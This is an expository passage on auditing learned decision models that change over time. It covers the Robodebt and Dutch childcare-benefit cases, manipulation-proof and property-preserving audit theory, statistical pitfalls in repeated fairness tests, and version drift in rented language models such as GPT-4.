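The table does not show why the model changed. New loan outcomes may have changed the weights, or an engineer may have switched the recorded times from local time to another time zone, so that evening applications now count as night-time. To separate these causes, the auditor would have to refit the model with the old code on the new data. If the new data caused the change, the auditor would still need to know whether borrowers had changed or whether the lender's refusals had removed some of them from the records.

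This difficulty needs both learning and change. When people edit a written rule, a comparison of the two texts shows what they altered, even if it doesn't show their motives. The table below treats only changes in the rule itself, since a change in the applicants can alter the refusal rate of any system:

| Difficulty | Fixed written rules | Edited written rules | Frozen learned model | Updated learned model |
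|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parameters do not reveal the rule | No | No | Usually | Usually |
| The auditor must estimate behaviour from samples | No | No | Usually | Usually |
| The rule changes after the audit | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The cause of the change is unclear | No | Rarely | No | Often |

In legal theory, stability and intelligibility have long been separate requirements. *Preserving the rule of law in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Greenstein, 2021) lists the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's eight principles, including that rules must be intelligible, that they must not change constantly, and that officials must apply them as declared. Freezing a learned model makes it stable but no easier to understand. Fuller wrote about law, so his principles apply more directly to a benefits agency than to a private lender.

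### Robodebt, a rule anyone could check

A readable rule can still do harm for years if nobody with the power to stop it acts on its flaws. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records the scheme used covered longer periods. When people did not supply payslips, the scheme spread the recorded income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

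Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. With no income in those fortnights, they are entitled to the full A$600. Their average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to A$200. The averaging rule therefore produces a debt of

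13 × (600 − 200) = A$5,200

although the person owes nothing.

None of the four difficulties applied. The rule fits in a sentence, its results can be worked out by arithmetic, and the averaging stayed the same. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

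Officials could already see the rule, so a more transparent model would not have helped here. They needed to compare the rule with the law and act on the result.

### The Dutch risk model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency, Toeslagen, ran a learned model each month to choose which applications for rent and childcare benefit its staff should check by hand. The model gave every new or changed application a risk score between 0 and 1. In a letter to parliament of 26 November 2021, the state secretary for finance reported that the average score was 0.05 and that over 90% of applications scored below 0.2 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as staffing allowed, without knowing the scores or the reasons for them.

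The model did not decide who was entitled to a benefit, but new applicants it selected sometimes waited months for their money, and staff applied the law so strictly that a family could lose its whole childcare benefit over a small error. The model was only one part of the wider childcare benefits scandal. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study, it selected more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom the state has also recognised as victims.

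*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published in July 2020, describes the model as "self-learning", as staff at the benefits agency had. According to the staff, the agency trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications to produce a scorecard, which assigned points to each value of each indicator, the agency's term for a feature. On the card for May 2018, an applicant without Dutch nationality received 8 points and a Dutch applicant received −1. The agency applied the card to all the applications in a month. People chose which indicators to offer the model, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the points changed after every case.

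It is less clear how often the agency refitted the model. The agency gave the authority eight scorecards: four from 2016, one from 2017, two from 2018 and one from April 2019. These dates would fit updates every few months. But in a second letter, dated 8 December 2021, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) wrote that the values of the indicators and the links between them could differ from month to month. If they did change every month, the eight scorecards cover only about a fifth of the 38 monthly runs from the first scorecard to the last.

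The model also helped produce its own training data. The first examples came mostly from applications staff had already checked, including some from a register of suspected fraud. Later examples included applications the model had selected, which created a feedback loop. Staff also checked some applications at random, which would have reduced the problem, but the letters don't give the proportion.

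The nationality indicator shows how hard it is to establish why a model changed. Its influence declined over the years, and the agency removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën attributed the decline to the model receiving more and more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, and said that clearer guidance in other languages may have contributed. That would be a change in the environment, but the decline could also have come from the data if staff checked more of these applicants and therefore recorded more correct applications among them.

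A third possibility is that another indicator partly replaced the nationality indicator. The agency also used the age of an applicant's citizen service number to tell how long the person had been in the country. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official analysis from April 2022, found that the numbers had a median age of 2 years among people selected for childcare checks, compared with 28 years among all recipients. Removing the nationality indicator therefore did not remove all information about nationality. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) acknowledged that earlier letters to parliament had not drawn attention to this second indicator.

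### What reviewers could reconstruct

The day after Amnesty International published *Xenophobic machines* (2021), a member of parliament asked the government to make the model public. The Dutch State Secretary for Finance replied that an IT application could not be turned into readable documents at the press of a button. The government instead released more than seventy documents, mainly working instructions and descriptions of data sources. It could not guarantee that the set was complete, because most of the documents had never entered a central archive.

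The analysis of April 2022 then tried to establish whom the model had selected and why. The surviving records set the limits:

- For 2013, the records were too incomplete to use.
- For 2014, the analysts found which applications staff had checked, but could not retrieve the indicator scores.
- For 2015 to 2019, they had the characteristics of the people selected, and compared them with all recipients in one monthly run from the middle of each year.

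These records were enough to describe the outcome. Staff had carried out about 92,000 checks on 79,000 people. Of the childcare applicants selected, 21% did not have Dutch nationality, compared with 4% of all recipients. Their average income was €14,948, compared with €38,485 for all recipients, and 23% had a partner, compared with 86%. The analysts note that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments, which explains part of the difference.

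The analysts could not compare the influence of individual indicators across the whole period because the indicators and their points had changed so often. They add that nobody could isolate one indicator's effect on the score because the indicators worked in combination. But "effect" could mean either the points an indicator added or how scores would differ if the model had been built without it. If the points simply add up, as the data protection authority describes, anyone with the card for May 2018 can see that lacking Dutch nationality added 9 points relative to a Dutch applicant. To find out how a model without that indicator would have scored people, a reviewer would have to refit the model, because the points for correlated indicators would also change. The reviewer would need the training examples and the code as well as the card.

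The agency checked the applications with the highest scores each month, so the cut-off depended on everyone else's applications and on how many staff were free. Even a complete score therefore does not explain why an application was selected. The same application could be checked one month and not the next without any change in the model.

The 2024 study tested whether staff had treated applicants selected by the model more harshly than people who came under review for other reasons. It did not assess whether the model had been right to select anyone, and referred to the earlier analysis for why reconstruction was impossible. The researchers compared 1,200 applications from each group and found no sign of harsher treatment. The comparison is weak for rent benefit, where staff had requested information in 423 of the 600 applications selected by the model but in only 12 of the 600 in the comparison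 group, which the researchers judged unsuitable.

Reviewers also depended on what officials told them. In 2017, the tax administration told the data protection authority that nationality played no part in selecting applicants for extra checks. The agency's director corrected this statement in 2019. The letter of December 2021 stated that a special fraud team's investigations had not used the model, but four months later the Staatssecretaris van Financiën reported that the agency had shared risk scores for such investigations. Neither learning nor updating causes this problem, since officials can also misdescribe a written rule.

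In 2021, the agency returned to written rules when it tested a possible successor. The system checked 500 rent applications for specific oddities, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. Its indicators had no variable weights, and staff knew why they were checking each case.

### An audit that fixes the answers

Better records would make it easier to review a model's past behavior, but an audit can also be designed so that its result stays valid after the model changes. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider an auditor who can query a company's model and wants to estimate its statistical parity gap. The auditor knows which family the model belongs to, such as linear classifiers. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model in that family that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries.

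The models that agree with all the recorded answers form the version space, V. If μ(h) is the gap of model h and m is the auditor's estimate, the audit is manipulation-proof to within ε when

|μ(h) − m| ≤ ε for every model h in V

Random sampling can fail this test badly. In an example based on theirs, one group has 200 possible applicants, the company refuses everyone in the other group, and the family contains every possible way of deciding the 200 cases. The auditor queries 100 of them at random and finds that the company accepts 40, so the estimated gap is 40 points. The company can then change its decisions on the other 100, making the true gap 20 points if it refuses them all or 70 if it accepts them all.

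Yan and Zhang therefore choose the queries one at a time. Their method assigns each version space a cost, which is the number of further queries that the auditor may need in the worst case:

Cost(V) = 0 if no two models in V have gaps more than 2ε apart

Cost(V) = 1 + min over queries x of (max over answers y of Cost(V after learning y)) otherwise

The auditor picks each query to minimise the number of further queries needed in the worst case, then reports the midpoint of the range of values still possible. It has been proved that no other deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case. Choosing queries this way is infeasible for large families of models, but a randomised method needs only slightly more queries and is practical if certain standard learning problems can be solved efficiently.

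In the simplest case, a lender refuses everyone whose debt ratio is above a single cut-off, which the auditor does not know. If the cut-off lies between 0% and 100%, a query about an applicant at 50% halves the range of possible values, and each further query at the midpoint of the remaining range halves it again. After seven queries, the auditor knows the cut-off to within 0.8 percentage points. The gap can then change only through the few applicants whose debt ratios lie in that range.

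The protection works because the answers on the audited points almost determine the model. An owner who may not change those answers cannot, with high probability, change much else, and Ajarra and Basu object that this leaves hardly any room for a useful update. Suppose a routine update changes 3% of decisions, about the share that changed after a small update in the income and credit card tests described earlier. If an audit fixed the answers to 100 typical cases, and the changes were independent, all 100 would stay the same only about 5% of the time, so the lender would usually break the guarantee even if every change corrected an error.

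### An audit that preserves only the property

Ajarra and Basu therefore allow individual answers to change as long as the audited property does not. The auditor receives a sample of cases with the current model's decisions and does not need to know what kind of model produced them. The model's owner also declares a strategic class, the set of models it may want to switch to. A lender that now uses logistic regression might declare all random forests up to a certain size.

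The prospect class is the part of the strategic class that preserves the property. In symbols, it contains every model f in the strategic class for which

|μ(f) − μ(f*)| ≤ ε

where f* is the model in that class whose gap is closest to the current model's. If the strategic class contains a model with exactly the current gap, the condition means that the gap may move by at most ε.

In weak auditing, the auditor must estimate the gap and find one model in the prospect class, with probability at least 1 − δ of doing both. In strong auditing, the auditor must find the whole prospect class. The list must be correct (every model on it preserves the property) and complete (it includes every model that does).

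Whether either is possible depends on how much freedom the owner keeps:

- **A finite list of candidate models.** Both weak and strong auditing are possible. The number of cases for weak auditing grows as (18/ε²) × ln(8K/δ), where K is the number of candidates. Taken at face value, with ε and δ at 5%, this is about 86,000 cases for a thousand candidates and 136,000 for a million.
- **An infinite class of limited flexibility.** Refitting the weights of a fixed formula is an example, since each weight can take any value. Weak auditing is possible, but listing every acceptable model is generally not feasible. Ajarra and Basu instead estimate the prospect ratio, which is the share of models drawn at random from the class that preserve the gap.
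- **A class of unlimited flexibility.** Neither kind of auditing is possible. Whatever sample the auditor sees, the class contains models that agree on it and differ everywhere else, as with the 200 applicants.

The statistical parity dimension measures how flexible a class of models is by counting the distinct ways it can treat members of two groups. Two patterns of decisions count as one if subtracting the second group's acceptance rate from the first's gives the same result in both. For example, a straight line can divide three points in a plane, not all on one line, into accepted and refused in eight ways. If two of the points belong to one group and the third to the other, the eight patterns give only five different results. A class is weakly auditable exactly when its statistical parity dimension is finite.

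Real models have a fixed number of parameters, so Ajarra and Basu regard unlimited flexibility as mainly a theoretical case. But the number of cases an audit needs grows at least in proportion to the dimension divided by ε². For a dimension of 10,000 and an ε of 5 percentage points, that is roughly 4 million cases. An update that is auditable in principle can therefore require far more cases than an auditor could practically check.

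Ajarra and Basu's experiments used records of criminal defendants and of school students. The original model was a logistic regression, and the updates replaced it with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students. To make the model classes manageable, they drew a fixed number of models from each, so the experiments do not show that an auditor could search a whole class.

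The method also has the auditor propose the company's next model, so the auditor is no longer entirely independent of the company. In a weak audit, the auditor approves the model they found, which may not be the one the owner prefers. The owner then has to adopt that model or ask for another check.

### The same gap with different decisions

A model in the prospect class can treat almost everyone differently from its predecessor. Suppose the lender has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and replaces its model with another that has the same statistical parity gap:

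| | Both approve | Only the old model approves | Only the new model approves | Both refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Women | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The old and new models each approve 60% of the men and 50% of the women, so an audit for statistical parity finds a 10-point gap both times. Yet the models make different decisions on 1,800 of the 2,000 applicants. The old model might rely on the debt ratio and the new one on the hour of application. Statistical parity does not depend on who repays, so the audit would not reveal that a shortcut had replaced a core feature.

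Another weakness of Ajarra and Basu's definition is that it uses the absolute difference in approval rates. A model that approves 50% of men and 60% of women has the same 10-point gap as one that approves 60% of men and 50% of women, so an update could reverse which group the lender favours and still preserve the audited property. Yan and Zhang keep the sign of the difference, so their measure would detect the reversal.

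An auditor can require updates to preserve more properties, and Ajarra and Basu show how their method extends to the error rate. Covering both the signed gap and the error rate would exclude many harmful updates. But each added property shrinks the prospect class, and if an audit protected every individual decision, the owner could not change the model's behaviour at all. The theory does not determine which properties an update must preserve, so someone has to choose them.

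### Records for reconstructing a decision

Neither theory helps an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused a loan two years ago. For that, the lender must have kept the right records. To repeat a past decision, a reviewer needs:

- the model version in use at the time, with all its parameters;
- the input as it stood then, including data from other registers, which their owners may since have corrected;
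- the code that turned the input into features;
- the thresholds, or, where a system selects the highest scores, the lowest score selected in that round;
- the system's output and any later change by staff.

These records show what the system did. To explain why the model had those parameters, the reviewer also needs:

- a snapshot of the training data, with a note of how each example entered it, for instance by random selection or because an earlier version had flagged it;
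- the training code, its settings and the random seed;
- a log of who added or removed features, and for what reason.

The saved parameters are necessary even if the lender keeps everything else, because retraining does not always produce exactly the same model. The training snapshot is most useful for finding out why a model changed. Without it, a reviewer can show that two versions differ but cannot test whether new data or new code caused the difference.

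Toeslagen documented another learned model in more detail in *Voorspellend model problematische schulden Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). The model predicted which parents would have trouble repaying childcare benefit within six months, so that the agency could offer them help. The agency retrained it periodically, and according to the document, retraining may change the indicators. Each such change requires a new assessment of privacy and bias. The agency replaced citizens' identification numbers in the training sets with encrypted values and kept both the training sets and the model's outputs for three years.

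A three-year limit on keeping records may be too short. If it had applied to the risk model, the analysts of April 2022 would have had records for only about the last seven months of its use. Keeping personal data longer also creates risks, so an agency has to weigh privacy against the time people may take to discover and challenge a decision. A lender that rents its model from an outside provider may be unable to keep the old version at all.

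## Testing a model again after it has changed

A lender that has kept old versions of its model can run them beside the current one to see what an update changed. An auditor has to design this comparison carefully, because one natural way of measuring the change gives the wrong answer on average. Repeating the check every month causes further problems, as do outcomes that take a long time to arrive.

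### Two versions on the same cases

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) describes how an auditor can test whether a series of updates widened or narrowed the gap between two groups. In each reporting period, the auditor draws new cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the model or to decide when to update it. The auditor scores these cases with both the current version and the original, frozen version. Because the people are the same, any difference between the two sets of decisions comes from the models.

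Suppose the lender's auditor looks at the true-positive rate, which is here the share of people who would repay that a model approves. The gap is the difference in this rate between two groups, and the quantity to estimate is

D = average over all periods of (|gap of the updated model| − |gap of the frozen model|)

A negative D means the updates narrowed the gap. Ceross and Zhu run the same comparison separately for the false-positive rate, which is the share a model approves among people who would default.

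The selective labels problem rules out the lender's loan book as a sample. The current model approved every borrower in it, so the measured gap between groups is zero however the model treats other applicants. Loans to randomly accepted applicants would avoid this, but there may be few of them. If 4% of a group's borrowers default, measuring the false-positive rate on 500 defaulters from that group would take 12,500 loans.

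### The bias in absolute gaps

Even a perfectly random sample can mislead. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the frozen model has a true-positive rate of 50% in both groups. The updated model has a rate of 50% in the larger group and 55% in the smaller one, so the updates have raised the gap from zero to 5 percentage points. In each period, the auditor has 2,000 relevant cases from the larger group and 500 from the smaller.

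Chance alone moves the measured gap of either model by about 2.5 points in a typical sample. For the frozen model, the measured gap is sometimes above zero and sometimes below, and these errors would cancel if the auditor kept the signs. The absolute value turns all of them positive, so the auditor measures an average gap of 1.99 points where there is none. The updated model's true gap is large enough that the sample rarely gets its direction wrong, and the average measurement is 5.04. The estimated rise is the difference between the two, 3.05 points instead of 5. With fewer cases the error is larger:

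| Cases per period (smaller group, larger group) | Average measured gap, frozen | Average measured gap, updated | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 8.93 | 9.79 | 0.86 |
| 100 and 400 | 4.46 | 6.13 | 1.67 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 1.99 | 5.04 | 3.05 |
| True values | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging over ten periods reduces the spread of the estimates to 31.6% of what it was, but they still center on the wrong value, 3.05. An auditor who computes a margin of error from the reduced spread will be more confident in that value.

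If the population were the same in all ten periods, the auditor could pool the cases first and take the absolute value once, which would cut the frozen model's measured gap to about 0.6 points. But pooling would partly hide a gap that favours one group in spring and the other in autumn. Reporting each model's gap with its sign as well is safer, because sampling error does not bias the signed figures.

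### More conclusions and more mistakes

The auditor also has to decide when an estimate is firm enough to support a conclusion. A common method is to draw thousands of bootstrap samples from the audit cases and recalculate D for each. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these recalculated values. The basic interval is the percentile interval reflected around the original estimate, so it has the same width. If the estimate is 2 points and the percentile interval runs from 0.2 to 3, the basic interval runs from 1 to 3.8.

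Ceross and Zhu use a margin of 0.5 points for illustration. The auditor declares an increase if the whole interval lies above +0.5, a reduction if it lies below −0.5, no material change if it lies between the two, and an inconclusive result otherwise. In the example above, the percentile interval is inconclusive and the basic interval shows an increase, although both come from the same data.

They tested these methods on 20 simulated histories of a model that its owner updated at fixed intervals while the data drifted. They audited each history 100 times, with 1,250 cases per period, and compared the conclusions with the true change. Coverage is the share of audits whose interval contained the true value, which should be 95%:

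| Interval | Coverage | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, with smaller resamples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

Switching from the percentile to the basic interval gave nearly five times as many correct conclusions but fourteen times as many wrong ones, so the share of conclusions that were wrong rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were that updating had reduced the gap, a result an owner would want to publish.

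No method was best throughout. In 64 further simulated settings, the basic interval had lower coverage than the percentile interval in 41 and higher coverage in 19. In the example with a rise of 5 points, the interval from a very cautious method that combines separate intervals for every rate always contained the true value, but it was inconclusive in all 2,000 audits. The percentile interval contained the true value in only 12% of those audits. It still correctly indicated an increase in 58% and never indicated a decrease, so an audit can be right about the direction of a change even when it is wrong about the size.

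These results come from logistic regressions on simulated data, so the exact error rates will not carry over to other systems. But an auditor who chooses the interval or the margin after seeing the data can often reach the conclusion they prefer. Ceross and Zhu recommend setting the margin beforehand and reporting how the auditor obtained the cases and what happened to each group.

The last item matters because a gap can narrow when one group is treated worse. Ceross and Zhu give an example using models that predict employment from US census data. Updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represents. In both calculations, the average false-positive rate for Black people was higher with updating.

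### Ten years of updates to surgical models

Updating models of real patients has both widened and narrowed gaps. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained random forests on cases from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then evaluated the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy of each model unchanged. Software monitored the other copy and corrected its predicted risks when they no longer matched the actual rates. The mortality model was corrected twice in ten years, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

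The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three frozen models. Updating brought this gap back to near its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model and made no difference in the pneumonia model. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not eliminate the gap between them.

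The same pneumonia model showed a different pattern in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. The frozen version's calibration stayed steady for women and worsened for men, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating helped men more than women, and in later years the updated model had a wider gap than the frozen one. An auditor who looked only at that gap would have recommended the frozen model, even though updating improved the predictions.

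The updates responded to errors in the whole population, which was 91% male, and this may explain why men benefited most. Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a significance threshold of 1% instead of the usual 5%. Their updates only rescaled the predicted risks. Retraining the forests could have changed which features the models relied on and affected individual groups more.

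### Why monthly tests raise false alarms

An auditor who checks a model every quarter for ten years will eventually see something alarming by chance. A test at the 5% level wrongly reports a gap in 5% of audits of a fair model. If the auditor runs it every month on new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

and over five years it is 95%. A lender that investigated every alarm would waste much of its effort, and staff might stop taking the alarms seriously.

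One remedy is to make each test stricter than the last, for instance by halving the significance level every month. The levels of 2.5%, 1.25% and so on never add up to more than 5%. But by the twelfth month, the auditor would report a gap only if a fair model had at most about a 1 in 80,000 chance of producing one that large, so serious problems that began late would go unnoticed for a long time.

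Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a sequential test instead, which allows the auditor to look at the data after every case. They explain it as a game. A sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the model favours one group. In each round she sees the decisions on one randomly chosen man and one randomly chosen woman, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and her money is multiplied by

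1 + λ × (decision on the man − decision on the woman)

The auditor chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, before she sees the decisions. If the model approves both groups equally often, her expected gain in every round is zero. By Ville's inequality, the chance that her money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. At the 5% level, she reports a gap when her money reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the game continues.

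Suppose the lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and the sceptic always bets λ = 0.2. In 100 rounds she can expect about 30 in which only the man is approved, each multiplying her money by 1.2, and 20 in which only the woman is approved, each multiplying it by 0.8. In the other rounds nothing changes. If the results match these expectations, her money develops as follows:

| Rounds | 60% of men and 50% of women approved | 50% of both approved |
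|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 20.5 | 0.05 |

The auditor would report the gap after about 300 pairs. If the lender approved 55% of men instead, the best fixed bet would be 0.1 and the auditor would need about 1,200 pairs, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. If the bet is too large, for example λ = 0.5, the sceptic would slowly lose her money even against the lender that approves 60% of men. Because nobody knows the gap in advance, Chugg and colleagues start with no bet and adjust λ after each round based on the results so far.

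The betting test was compared with conventional ones on data about credit defaults, census records and health insurance. Repeating a conventional test without correction produced far too many false alarms. Repeating it at ever stricter significance levels was usually slower than betting. This corrected version also exceeded its stated rate of false alarms in some cases when a fair model gave way to an unfair one after 400 rounds, because its guarantee assumes that the data do not change.

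### One test across several versions

The betting test needs no adjustment when the lender retrains its model. It now tests the assumption that no version has a gap at any time, and the money carries over from one version to the next. Chugg and colleagues prove that if a lasting gap appears later, the test finds it about as quickly as it would have from a fresh start. This result depends on their method of adjusting the bet. The sceptic who always bet 0.2 would have lost 95% of her money during 300 rounds with a fair model, and would then need about 600 rounds to reach 20.

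A gap that appears in one version and disappears in the next may still go unreported. An alarm in the fourteenth month means only that some version had a gap, so the auditor still has to examine the saved versions to find out which one.

Requiring a gap of exactly zero is also unrealistic. To allow a tolerance of 8 points, for example, the sceptic splits her money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts the tolerance from the difference in every round. The time needed then depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance. If the true gap is 10 points, only 2 of them count, so the test takes at least 25 times as long as it would with a tolerance of zero.

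Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) found the same difficulty with another sequential test in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. After each query, their auditor compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance and a gap within it, and stops when one fits clearly better. When a model's gap was close to the tolerance, the auditor often ran out of queries before reaching an answer. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes let the auditor use far fewer queries, but it helped little near the tolerance.

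They also found that the choice of fairness standard affects how much data an audit needs. An audit for statistical parity can use every case. Equal opportunity compares true-positive rates, so the audit can use only people whose actual outcome was positive, and the auditor must know the outcomes.

### Late and missing labels

A lender can measure its statistical parity gap on the day of an update, but it has to wait until borrowers repay or default to measure errors. If that takes six months and the lender updates its model monthly, an audit of errors always describes a version the lender has already replaced.

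*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates the delay with a simulated detector that raises an alarm when precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, drops by more than 5%. The alarm came soon after the decline began if labels were available at once, and several steps later if they took a week. With a month's delay, it never came during the simulation, mostly because a month corresponded to 18 of the simulation's 20 steps. But the same problem arises in any system whose outcomes take longer to arrive than its owner can wait.

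*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time before labels arrive a blind period, when overseers have to rely on substitutes of unknown quality. A widely used substitute estimates a model's accuracy from its own predicted probabilities. If the lender's model gives a group of borrowers a 4% risk of default, the method estimates that a prediction of repayment will be right for 96% of them. If their true risk has risen to 12%, it will be right for only 88%, so the estimate is 8 points too high. The method therefore tends to overestimate accuracy when the link between features and outcomes has changed.

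Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, monitor how much different predictive models disagree on new cases. They aim to raise an alarm only when a change in the data makes the model worse, since many changes are harmless. Their tests included a large set of hospital records. No method that uses only features and predictions can detect every failure. If applicants look the same as before and only their chance of repaying has changed, the lender would have to wait for outcomes to detect the change.

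Averaging errors over a model's whole time in use can add to the delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests this average while controlling the rate of false alarms. Suppose a model gets 5% of cases wrong for two years and then 10%. The average since the start takes another six months to reach 6%. A monitor that used only recent cases would respond sooner, but its results would vary more by chance.

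*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tests software that chooses between those responses to drift. It shows that faster labels are not always better for a system that reacts to them automatically.

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), shorter delays improved results on some data streams, but removing the delay made results much worse on another. Giving the software the option to alert a person also reduced hasty retraining. In one setting, it retrained 60 times before the planned change in the data, compared with 510 for a simpler version. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, because the data were already drifting.

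### What changed in GPT-4 in 2023

All these methods assume that the owner controls the updates or at least knows about them. An organisation that rents a language model often does neither. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave an early demonstration in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by putting the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models are long out of date, but the dispute over the results is still useful to anyone who compares versions.

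Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy in telling primes from other numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also seemed to get worse at programming. In March, 52% of its answers to 50 programming problems ran without edits, but only 10% did in June.

The programming result reflected a change of format. The June version put its code between marks that tell a website to display it as code, and the test counted those marks as errors. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical commentary, objected that Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code itself was correct. The later edition of their study removed the extra text and checked the code, and found that the share of correct answers rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

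The commentary also objected that the first edition had used only prime numbers. In the commentary's own test of 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime". The commentary concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the default guess had changed. The later edition used 500 primes and 500 other numbers, and the March version still scored 84.0%, whereas always guessing "prime" would have scored 50%. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. The commentary had left out numbers with small factors, while the later edition drew its non-primes at random, so many were even or ended in 5 and were easy to recognise.

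Part of the remaining decline came from a difference in how the two versions followed instructions. The researchers had asked both for step-by-step reasoning, but the March version's answers averaged 638 characters and the June version's about 4. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%.

According to the commentary, a model's capabilities should stay largely the same between versions, but cheap and frequent further training can change its behaviour. This distinction matters less to a lender whose software reads "approve" or "refuse" from the model's reply. If the reply's format changes and the software fails, applicants get no decision, however capable the model is. An audit should count these failures separately from changes in the model's judgement, because the lender can fix format failures by changing its own software.

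Language models can also give different answers to the same question without any update. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Without these repeated runs, they could not have known that most of the difference between versions was not due to chance.

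### An audit repeated after a year

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked whether an audit of a rented model still holds a year later. Each model, playing a venture capital investor, read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and in the founder's name, which suggested gender and origin. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

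The study made 248,400 calls to the models over 13 months, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Of the four models in the first round, only one was still available in the same way a year later. The table gives the elite premium, the extra investment for founders from elite universities, in standard deviations of the amounts:

| Model in September 2025 | Premium | What happened to it | Premium of its successor, September 2026 |
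|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.47 | Still available under the same name | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 0.42 | Google shut it down in June 2026 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.24 | The hosting company withdrew the access route in May 2026 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 0.23 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | 0.51 |

The premium for an elite degree was positive in all 16 runs of the models. In October 2026, Facchini also tried six models on six different pitches and found clear evidence of the premium in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The direction of the effect therefore changed much less than the models did. An elite degree may be a legitimate reason to invest, and the study does not call the premium unfair. It used the premium as an effect large enough to follow over time.

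The size of the elite premium depends on the unit. Mistral's premium more than doubled in standard deviations but fell in euros, from about €24,000 to €20,000, because the new model's amounts varied much less. DeepSeek's premium shifted from how much money founders received towards whether they received any. The gap in the chance of receiving money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who measured only those amounts would have reported an improvement.

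GPT-4.1 provides the cleanest test because Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated version in both years. Its premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and was 0.38 in a repeat test five weeks later. A joint test of nine effects, including those of gender and origin, indicated that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). No single effect was significant in a stricter test that treats the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the independent observations. There is fairly good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but only weak evidence that the premium shrank. The 2025 responses also contain no record of which model produced them.

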